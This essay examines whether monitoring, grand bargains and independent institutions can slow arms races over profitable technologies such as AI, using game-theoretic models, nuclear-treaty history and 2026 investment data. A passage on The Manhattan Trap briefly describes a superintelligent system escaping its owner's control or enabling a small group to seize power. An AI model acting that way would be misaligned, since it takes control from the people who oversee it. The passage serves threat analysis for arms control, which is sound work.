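# Whether monitoring, grand bargains and independent institutions can slow arms races over economically productive technologies

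## Arms races over profitable technologies and the three proposed remedies

In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other, at a cost both would prefer to avoid. States have sometimes slowed such races by monitoring each other's forces, trading concessions across several disputes at once, and handing inspection to a body that neither side controls. Much of that experience comes from nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. Governments and researchers now ask whether the same remedies could slow the competition over artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike the owners of missiles, the owners of AI expect to make money from it.

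### Arms races and arms control

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each built battleships in response to the other's building programme. Both paid for larger fleets, and it is hard to argue that either became much safer. International relations scholars usually explain why governments continue a race that both would rather stop by the security dilemma, a term that John Herz coined in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978. A state arms to protect itself, but its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, leaving the first state less secure. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, traces the problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a promise, which is why the dilemma persists even when every state prefers peace. Today, for example, a spacecraft that clears debris with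 a net could also seize a working satellite, so a rival that sees one in orbit has reason to build its own, whatever the first state intended.

Arms control is an agreement among states to limit the number, kinds or use of their weapons. The states have to police it themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers and states could back up their promises with evidence, points out that a treaty helps states coordinate but does not enforce anything. A state that suspects its rival of secretly building a banned weapon has an incentive to do the same.

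For that reason many agreements provide for monitoring and verification, terms that are often used interchangeably. Monitoring is gathering information about what the other side is doing, and verification is judging from that information whether it is keeping the agreement. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) on long-range nuclear weapons, used both. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Inspectors also kept a round-the-clock presence at certain facilities, where they could examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold a limited item. Each government then verified compliance by judging from the satellite pictures and inspectors' reports whether the other had stayed within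 the limits. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent presence at missile factories and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges, perhaps because constant monitoring is expensive and the two sides had come to trust each other more.

### Technologies that earn an income

A technology is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. The term alone distinguishes little, since nearly all technology is dual use to some degree. Even a long-range missile has a civilian counterpart in the rocket that launches satellites. But a missile in a silo earns nothing, and its owner pays to build, guard and eventually dismantle it, so a treaty that removes it saves money.

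A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of an economy. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare AI with other technologies by how many fields each affects and how deeply it changes them. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and little else. Early information technology spread through much of the economy but raised productivity only mildly. The three authors expect advanced AI to change many fields deeply.

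Unlike a warhead, AI is therefore a productive technology, meaning that it brings a state economic returns apart from its military value. A firm may buy AI to write software or design drugs, and a government may want the resulting jobs and tax revenue. Both would lose some of these benefits under an agreement to hold AI back. A technology's forgone return is the part of its economic return that a state gives up by keeping an agreement, and it is close to zero for a missile.

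Income also turns into military power, so even a government that cared only about its armed forces would hesitate to give it up. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the industrial revolution to make this point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. Many things besides machinery contributed to that outcome, but both a finance minister and a general could conclude from these figures that falling behind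 in a general-purpose technology is dangerous.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that far exceeds human ability, argues that such a race is wasteful even if the spending brings economic growth, because rivalry pulls resources within AI development towards less socially beneficial work. If so, rivals could still gain from restraint, but they would have to weigh that gain against the income they would lose.

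### The case for doubting the remedies

When two sides race to develop something that is only a weapon, both spend money on the race, and both save money if they agree to stop. The main obstacle to agreement is mistrust, often mixed with disputes over other matters. The three remedies address these problems. Monitoring lets each side see whether the other is keeping its word. A grand bargain settles several disputes at once, so that concessions on one can be exchanged for concessions on another. An independent institution is a permanent body, not controlled by any one party, that inspects, reports or decides on compliance. Its findings may be trusted where a rival's accusations would not be.

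When a technology is economically productive, a state that trusted its rival completely might still refuse to sign an agreement limiting it, because the state would lose income for as long as the agreement lasted. Even perfect monitoring would not make up for that loss. The three remedies also become harder to apply. Inspectors would have to enter firms as well as military bases. The concessions in a grand bargain would have to cover lost growth, and nobody can say in advance how large that would be. An independent institution would need authority over companies that have strong reasons to lobby against it.

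The history of nuclear arms control is only weak evidence that these remedies would work for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports over fifty years of international monitoring and verification in nuclear arms control, and over a dozen agreements that require verification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many of the measures now proposed for AI have precedents in proposals to control nuclear weapons. If the nuclear agreements worked because the parties gave up things that earned them nothing, their success is poor evidence about AI, which is profitable.

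That premise is only partly true. Reactors generate electricity, and most states that run them accept international inspection. The chemical industry operates under a ban on chemical weapons. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states agreed to restrict profitable refrigerants and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though no weapon was involved. These cases suggest that the return states give up matters more than the total return. A state under nuclear inspection keeps its power stations and their revenue. An agreement on AI that restricted only military uses might likewise require states to give up little economic return, provided that inspectors could tell those uses from others.

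Income can even make an agreement easier, since a party that owns something valuable can offer to share it. *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The paper models a pact in which the leader in a technology shares other discoveries with a laggard that stays out of one line of work.

AI's military value, rather than the income it generates, might explain the poor prospects of AI agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If they are right, great powers might refuse to limit AI for its military value alone, and the economic return they would give up would only be a second obstacle. Because AI has both high military and high economic value, we could not tell from a refusal alone which was decisive.

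The argument draws on three literatures. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu ask whether treaties restrain the states that join them or merely attract states that would have held back anyway. Their best-known evidence concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they conclude did restrain its members. Charles Glaser, a theorist of arms races, has proposed a grand bargain in which the United States would make a concession on Taiwan in exchange for Chinese concessions elsewhere in East Asia. His bargain covers territory and military commitments, not technologies that make both sides richer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study how the features of a technology limit the institutions that states can design to control it. Their chapter in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*,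 puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely intertwined.

None of these studies was designed to test the effect of economic returns. Vaynman and Volpe come closest, since they ask how widely the civilian economy uses a technology. But their concern is that inspectors who could verify an AI agreement would also see military and economic secrets. A state could solve that problem entirely and still be unwilling to lose the income. The claim that profit weakens all three remedies is therefore an inference from the three literatures, and a reader could accept all their findings and still reject it.

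Other accounts of arms control treat income as a side issue or leave it out. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives four conditions that favour restraint, none of which concerns civilian earnings: a clear line between banned and permitted weapons, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, some means of checking compliance, and a small number of states whose consent is necessary. Dasdan lists the convergence of economic and military motives as one of eight features that make AI harder to govern than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difficulty is due to that feature.

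### Whether AI competition is an arms race at all

Many specialists reject the phrase "AI arms race". It was already common in headlines when Scharre criticized it in 2021. Researchers had used it in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, and Pentagon officials had since adopted it, in one case while calling for more investment in AI. In his CNAS article, Scharre accepts that states compete to put AI to military use, but argues that this competition doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race, because AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a tank. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars could affect the danger from AI, cites Scharre's work for the further points that military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth rates that mark real arms races, and that the rivalry looks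 more like an ordinary security dilemma.

The objection based on military spending could stop applying within a few years, because defence budgets can change and AI could later pass a spending test that it failed in 2021. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology will still apply, however much armies spend on AI.

A narrower use of the term avoids both objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole but agree that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications. This seems the most defensible position. Two states that answer each other's autonomous drones with more drones are in an arms race in the ordinary sense. Competing to subsidise AI in hospitals and banks is not an arms race, although it may contribute to one.

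The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy renewed the criticism of the arms race metaphor in mid-2026 with an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). One of its essays, *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), suggests that people mistake a fight for market share among a few American and Chinese companies for a race between states. It considers the metaphor harmful to every country except the United States and China, because it makes AI policy look like a matter of choosing a side. According to the essay, a middle power's real interest lies in its place in global supply chains and in reducing its exposure to foreign suppliers. The essay also says that AI has yet to prove itself as a source of growth. If so, the return that states would give up by holding back is for now largely an expected one. But governments act on expectations, and a state that believes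 AI will make it rich will bargain on that basis.

Others still describe AI development as a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, notes that the United States has publicly committed itself to winning a race that it characterises as economic and technological.

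The "arms race" label matters partly because it can lead governments to adopt domestic policies that harm their own countries, whether or not the label is accurate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, contends that the arms race story has led governments to sacrifice regulation for speed without gaining the security they hoped for. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) had earlier warned policymakers to examine each new claim of a "race" calmly and to beware of what Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up that leaves a state worse off than a more restrained policy would have. Scharre worried that the perception of a race could push armed forces to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems.

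The label also affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is a build-up of particular weapons, states can try to limit those weapons. In a security dilemma, evidence about intentions may help more than a cap on numbers, but such evidence is hard to get when military and civilian work look alike. *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race*, an Oxford thesis, argues that this ambiguity leads states to compete as a precaution.

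*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, offers a third diagnosis, the most awkward for anyone drafting an agreement. It classes the American and Chinese competition mainly as a "latent" arms race, a contest over enabling resources such as semiconductors, computing power and talent. A treaty that counted weapons would miss that contest, while one that covered chips and computing power would restrict the same resources from which firms and governments expect their income.

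## Working out whether rivals would gain from restraint

An agreement that restricted chips and computing power would reduce its parties' income, and a government deciding whether to sign has to compare that loss with what it would lose by racing. A small game can illustrate the comparison, though its numbers are invented and do not estimate anything for a real country. The game separates two questions that negotiators easily confuse: whether both states would be better off holding back, and whether either could rely on the other to do so.

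### One choice for two states

Two states each decide whether to develop a technology or refrain. A state that develops earns an economic return *e* and pays a cost *k*. If it develops alone, it also gains a strategic advantage *a* and its rival loses the same amount. If both develop, the advantages cancel. Each developer also creates a danger, such as an accident or a war begun by miscalculation, with an average loss of *h* to each state. All four quantities are in whatever common unit a government uses to weigh security against money.

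| Payoff to a state | Its rival restrains | Its rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 0 | −*a* − *h* |
| It develops | *e* + *a* − *k* − *h* | *e* − *k* − 2*h* |

Each state gets 0 if both restrain themselves and *e* − *k* − 2*h* if both develop the technology. Both therefore do better by restraining only if *e* is less than *k* + 2*h*, meaning that the return is smaller than the cost of development plus the danger from two programmes. A missile in a silo has an *e* of zero, so it easily meets this condition. Once a technology returns more than it costs to develop, so that *e* exceeds *k*, only the shared danger can make mutual restraint worthwhile.

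The strategic advantage is missing from that condition because neither side has it when both develop, but it adds to the temptation to cheat. By developing, a state changes its own payoff by *e* + *a* − *k* − *h*, whatever its rival does. If that sum is positive and *e* is below *k* + 2*h*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by developing but both end up worse off than if neither had.

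Suppose that *a* is 4 and that *k* and *h* are each 2. The limit on *e* is then 6, and the temptation equals *e*. If the return *e* is 4, a state that develops alone gets 4 and the state left behind gets −6. If both develop, each gets −2, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both held back.

### What it takes to keep the agreement

Rivals that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating by going back to the race. Assume first that a state always detects its rival's cheating by the end of the period, and that it then develops forever. The cheat collects *e* + *a* − *k* − *h* once and *e* − *k* − 2*h* in every later period. How much the later losses count depends on the discount factor, the weight a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 next year counts as a loss of 9 today. Cheating doesn't pay if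 the discount factor is at least

(*e* + *a* − *k* − *h*) / (*a* + *h*).

With the numbers above, this comes to *e*/6. As the return rises, a government has to care more about the future for an agreement to hold. An impatient government, perhaps one facing an election, may cheat on an agreement that a more secure government would keep.

Real inspectors miss things. If they catch a cheat only with some probability in each period, the cheat goes on collecting until they do. At a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest detection probability that makes cheating unprofitable is

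(1/9) × *e* / (6 − *e*).

The numerator is what the cheat gains in each period before detection, and 6 − *e* is what it loses in each period after the race resumes. The factor of 1/9 reflects the government's patience.

| Return given up (*e*) | Discount factor needed if detection is certain | Detection probability needed per period at a discount factor of 0.9 | Average wait before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
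| 2 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 18 periods |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 4.5 periods |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.8 periods |
| 5.4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 period |
| Between 5.4 and 6 | Above 0.90 | Unattainable | None is short enough |
| Above 6 | None suffices | Nothing to enforce | Not applicable |

If a period is a year, inspectors could take an average of 18 years to catch a cheat when the return is 2, but they would have to average less than two years when it is 5. Raising the return two and a half times therefore raises the necessary detection probability tenfold. This is because income makes cheating more rewarding and also makes the punishment milder, since a state that goes back to racing still gets the income. Between 5.4 and 6, both states would still prefer mutual restraint, but even perfect inspection could not hold them to it at that level of patience. Above 6, they prefer the race, so better inspection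 would not help.

If military value *a* rises from 4 to 10 while the return stays at 2, the necessary detection probability rises from 0.06 to 0.22, but the limit on *e* remains 6. Greater military value therefore makes an agreement harder to police without removing the reason to have one. This can partly show why a great power refuses to limit AI. A power that would sign if inspection improved probably fears that a rival would cheat, while one that would refuse even with perfect inspection probably expects too much income from AI or sees too little danger in it.

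A state may also expect to win the race. The game treats the two states as equals, but real rivals seldom are. Suppose the leader expects to keep an advantage of 2 even when both sides develop. It then gains from an agreement only if the return *e* is below 4, rather than 6, while the laggard gains if *e* is below 8. If *e* is 5, the laggard would gain and the leader would lose, so the laggard would have to offer something in exchange for the leader's restraint.

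### The return that an agreement leaves in place

The conditions above assume that a state that restrains itself gives up all of *e*, but few agreements require that much. If an agreement preserves a share *s* of the return, for instance by allowing civilian uses, each state receives *se* whatever else it does. That amount therefore cancels out of every comparison, and (1 − *s*)*e* replaces *e* in all the conditions.

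If an agreement banned a technology with a return of 8 outright, each state would get 0 from restraint and 2 from the race, so neither would sign. If the agreement preserved three-quarters of the return, each would get 6 from restraint. The forgone return would be only 2, and a detection probability of 0.06 would again be enough. How easy a technology is to restrain depends on the forgone return, which can be small however profitable the technology is. A technology worth 20 under an agreement that preserves nine-tenths of its return also has a forgone return of 2, so it is exactly as easy to restrain as this one. It is easier to restrain than a technology worth 5 under a total ban, where the forgone return is 5.

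The calculation treats the permitted activity as harmless. If licensed civilian work also builds military advantage, or carries some of the danger, the agreement restrains less than it appears to. Its effect therefore depends heavily on how well inspectors can distinguish civilian from military uses.

### Why published models disagree

Theorists have modelled the race to advanced AI many times and reached conclusions ranging from hopeful to bleak. Much of the disagreement is about what a state gets if it develops advanced AI while its rival holds back. If that outcome is better for the state than mutual restraint, it will want to cheat even on a partner it trusts. If it is worse, because the AI would endanger the winner too, the state will race only out of fear that the other side is racing.

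*The Manhattan Trap* takes the second view. It accepts that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But it argues that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. The project might provoke an attack on its data centres before it was finished, and the finished system could give a few people within the country the means to seize power. A state that was sure its rival had stopped would therefore stop too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer restraint.

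The paper illustrates this with a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, the table gives that state 2 and its rival 0. This contradicts the text, because a state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival does. With those two entries swapped, the table fits the argument, and a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

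That conclusion depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. The corrected table makes lone restraint only one point worse than mutual racing, although the paper describes being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. Suppose that, in the game above, the danger lowers each state's payoff by 5 in total, however many states develop, and keep *a* at 4, *k* at 2 and *e* at 2. A lone developer now gets −1, mutual development gives each state −5, and a state that restrains alone gets −9. This is still a trust dilemma, but a state should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the return rises to 4, the lone developer gets 1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, so income can change the kind of problem that negotiators face as well as its difficulty.

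*The Manhattan Trap* largely avoids this difficulty by narrowing its claim. It concedes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed and argues only for controlling superintelligence projects, which it expects to be distinguishable from most civilian work and not yet part of the economy. In the game, rivals would then give up almost no economic return by holding back. This is harder to maintain now than when the paper appeared, because companies are building the largest data centres in the hope of profit, and a limit on what they may train there would cost them some of it.

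*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument and calculates where the game changes type. If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the race is a stag hunt only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50 per cent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The post adds that when the chance of catastrophe is very low, the game can become a "Deadlock", in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. This is the region above 6 in the illustration.

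*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the most exact account of what separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game. In its model, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the one that adopts it later receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is smaller, they are in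 a coordination game and an agreement could hold.

Their second model adds something that most of this literature omits, the income that countries earn along the way. Time passes in rounds, and in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. Until it arrives, each country earns *C* per round if both keep to the normal pace, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If the countries fix their strategies in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

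((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Abraham and colleagues list a high *p*, meaning that AGI is probably some way off, among the conditions that make cooperation easier. This is true if the normal pace earns more in the meantime. If acceleration earns more, as it may when each new model brings in customers, a high *p* makes cooperation harder, because a country will give up less ordinary income to avoid a danger that seems remote. Suppose that *A* exceeds *B* by 10, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 5. When *p* is 0.5, restraint survives as long as it costs a country less than 3 per round in lost income. When *p* is 0.9, that limit falls to one third.

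Dasdan's conclusion is the most pessimistic. He argues that a state or firm gains by accelerating whatever its competitors do, because it takes the lead if they hold back and avoids falling behind if they accelerate. He adds that AI development happens in software and that nobody can verify an agreement to slow it. In the repeated game, this means that the chance of detecting cheating is close to zero, so no agreement survives if there is anything to gain by cheating.

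Dasdan considers the objection that a likely winner might prefer the race. He replies that a catastrophe would strike the winner too, that nobody knows who will win, and that a lead may not last. But he also suggests that the expected value of winning is negative, which undermines his own argument. A state that expected winning to leave it worse off would have no reason to accelerate once its rivals had stopped, so it would be in the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*. Dasdan concedes that governments may discount the danger, but argues that they would still waste resources on duplicated research and bidding wars for talent. That is a good reason to cut duplication, but it justifies general restraint only if the waste exceeds the income from the technology.

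The race could also continue when winning has a negative value, if a side did not make itself safer by stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a contest in which both sides suffer a catastrophe whoever causes it. The shared loss cancels out when each side compares moving first with waiting, leaving only the fear of coming second. In the two-state game, by contrast, a state that stops removes its own share of the danger, *h*, even if its rival carries on.

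This difference matters most when there are many developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit everyone anyway, each firm may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). A market divided among more firms also puts more of its resources into speed.

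The result is encouraging for a treaty between states, because a government that can bind all its firms at once does not face the problem that each firm faces alone. Firms might welcome common rules for the same reason. But limits on resources can backfire. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, a firm with more resources may devote more of them to safety. In such a market, a cap on computing power could slow the race and still leave the eventual system less safe.

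*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but objects that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. If so, a government cannot take its rival's behaviour as given, as such games assume it can. In the extreme case where the rival always copies it, neither can get the lone developer's payoff, and the only alternatives are mutual restraint and mutual development. Mutual restraint is then better if the forgone return is below *k* + 2*h*.

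### When states choose how safely to race

Most of these games give each side only two options. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race already under way, in which each state chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each state has some research capability, and every unit of safety it adds reduces its performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology and succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level; otherwise, a disaster strikes everyone. If the winner succeeds, the loser still benefits, but by less, and the difference is the model's measure of enmity.

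The results depend on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If luck decides most of the outcome, a state gains little by cutting corners. If the better performer is sure to win, and each side knows the other's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses half of full safety, and a leader with no margin chooses none. At an enmity of 0.45, the same lead is enough for full safety. Enmity might be lower in a race for a profitable technology, since the loser can often buy or copy it and share in the income. Economic returns may therefore make a race safer, even as they make it harder to stop.

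Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Openness lowers the risk if it shows that the two sides are far apart, because the laggard may give up and the leader can take more care. If it shows that they are close, both cut corners on safety. In their main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive, in which case it is more dangerous.

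Two episodes from the Cold War illustrate the two effects. The American air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close competitor and set off a rush to catch up. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it. Still, they suggest that two closely matched rivals should be wary of exchanging information about their progress without also agreeing on limits.

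### What AI earns now and what investors expect

Whether AI falls above or below the limit in the game depends on *e*, and on evidence from late 2026 the answer is very different for present and expected income. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Yet the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 per cent.

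Most of this is income from building AI, so it is weak evidence of the income from using it. In the game, spending on data centres is part of the cost *k*. Productivity gains are part of *e*, and Furman sees only small and debatable signs of them so far. Company executives are somewhat more positive. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, they credited AI with raising their firms' labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected 3.0 per cent in 2026. These figures are the executives' own estimates, and an average across firms can differ from the gain for the whole economy.

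Furman's simulation also suggests that if the construction boom ended and the related gains in share prices disappeared, American growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. He cautions that this is the result of a single model, and it leaves out any productivity gains that the country would miss. An agreement that ended the boom might reduce growth far more in a chip exporter such as Taiwan. *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, published in the Hindustan Times in May 2026, attributes a Taiwanese trade surplus of 24 per cent of GDP to the boom.

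The same article shows how easily a government could overestimate how much it has at stake. Computer spending appeared to contribute 1.7 percentage points of America's 2 per cent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026. After subtracting imports, the economist Ernie Tedeschi put the contribution at 0.4 points. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was predicting that AI would add 2 points to growth over the year.

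Expected income from AI is much larger. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer it from what companies are willing to spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense only if the firms expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by a factor of about 2.7. AI would then add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow. They contrast this with an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who looked at the individual tasks AI can perform and estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

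Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the same five companies will invest more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and that they increasingly rely on leases, private credit and other outside finance. He projects $10.3 trillion of American investment in the buildout between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took.

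But investment is an imperfect guide to what a country would give up. Wachter and Wachter assume the firms are investing sensibly, and the firms may be wrong. A firm may also spend heavily to take customers from a competitor, which enriches its shareholders without adding much to national income. And if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that companies can be drawn into a race they would rather avoid, some of the spending reflects fear of other firms. Investors clearly expect large returns, but the investment figures probably overstate the return to the country.

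The small gains so far don't prove the optimists wrong. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), describes the usual sequence for a general-purpose technology: it improves and becomes cheaper, firms then invest in it and adopt it, and only afterwards does productivity measurably rise. In 2026 we would expect to see heavy investment with little to show for it whether AI was going to be very productive or disappointing.

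Income could also turn into lasting power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, models a leader that spends its earnings on more computing hardware and improves its technology with what it learns from deploying AI widely. Under some assumptions the follower catches up, and under others a modest lead grows until the follower can no longer compete. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it describes a possibility, not a forecast. But it means *e* and *a* may not be separate quantities. If every unit of return in the two-state game also added half a unit of strategic advantage, the discount factor needed at a return of 4 would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

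The gap between present and expected income affects when states can agree. If they counted only what AI earns today, they would lose little income by pausing, and a moderate view of the danger would justify it. But a government patient enough to value future restraint will also value future income. Suppose both sides know that *e* will exceed 6 from a certain date, and that the race will resume then. Neither can be punished for cheating just before that date, so neither has a reason for restraint in the last period before it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Abraham and colleagues point out that a prisoner's dilemma with a known end unravels like this. Uncertainty about the date can save the agreement, and so can terms that let the parties keep more of the return as it grows. If *e* reached 20, the agreement would have to preserve more than 70 per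 cent of it for mutual restraint to remain worthwhile, and 90 per cent to be as easy to enforce as an agreement under which the parties forgo 2.

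## Choosing what to limit when civilian and military uses overlap

Exempting civilian uses from a limit keeps the economic return that states give up small, but only if inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) provides the most systematic evidence on which technologies allow such an exemption. It sorts modern weapons technologies by two properties, distinguishability and integration.

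### What inspectors need to see and what else they learn

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and material, while some lethal microbes with peaceful uses are too small to see.
- **Development pathway.** Some weapons come from the same equipment and processes as their civilian counterparts, and others need a production line of their own.
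- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep a technology in different places from civilian users, or operate it in visibly different ways.
- **Speed of conversion.** If a civilian factory needs a year to switch to weapons, other states have a year in which to notice.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It has two attributes, both taken from economists' work on general-purpose technologies: pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of a technology's uses, and marginal cost, which is the cost of making and using one more unit. Small drones are cheap and have many uses in both spheres, so their integration is high. Nuclear technology is expensive and has a few important uses, so its integration is low. Integration can also differ between the two spheres. Armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little except setting off avalanches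 safely.

An agreement needs more monitoring when military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. A satellite photograph may be enough to tell whether a shipyard is building a battleship, but inspectors have to go inside a uranium enrichment plant to tell whether it is supplying a power station or a bomb.

Integration determines what else inspectors learn. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors also see how many military drones a factory could build in wartime, which helps their own side choose targets. They may also see a new power system that a competitor would like to copy. By contrast, an inspector at a reactor learns very little about the country's army. Arms control involves a transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit.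 Vaynman had earlier modelled this trade-off with Andrew Coe.

### Four combinations and a case of each

Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table shows how many episodes Vaynman and Volpe place in each combination, and how many of those produced an agreement according to the outcomes they list.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
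|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 episodes, 2 agreements (long-range missiles after 1970) | 6 episodes, 3 agreements (nuclear technology) |
| **Wide use** | 16 episodes, 16 agreements, 3 of them imposed on defeated powers (warships) | 5 episodes, 1 agreement, with no means of verification (anti-satellite weapons) |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once American analysts could distinguish them from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the United States demanded inspections of both missile bases and space-launch sites. American analysts had concluded in 1962 that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. By 1971 the analysts could easily tell missiles from space rockets, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.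 The superpowers then agreed to limit long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Other scholars credit better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences in the rockets and their launch sites. Both explanations are probably right, since a state can use a missile silo as evidence only if it can photograph it.

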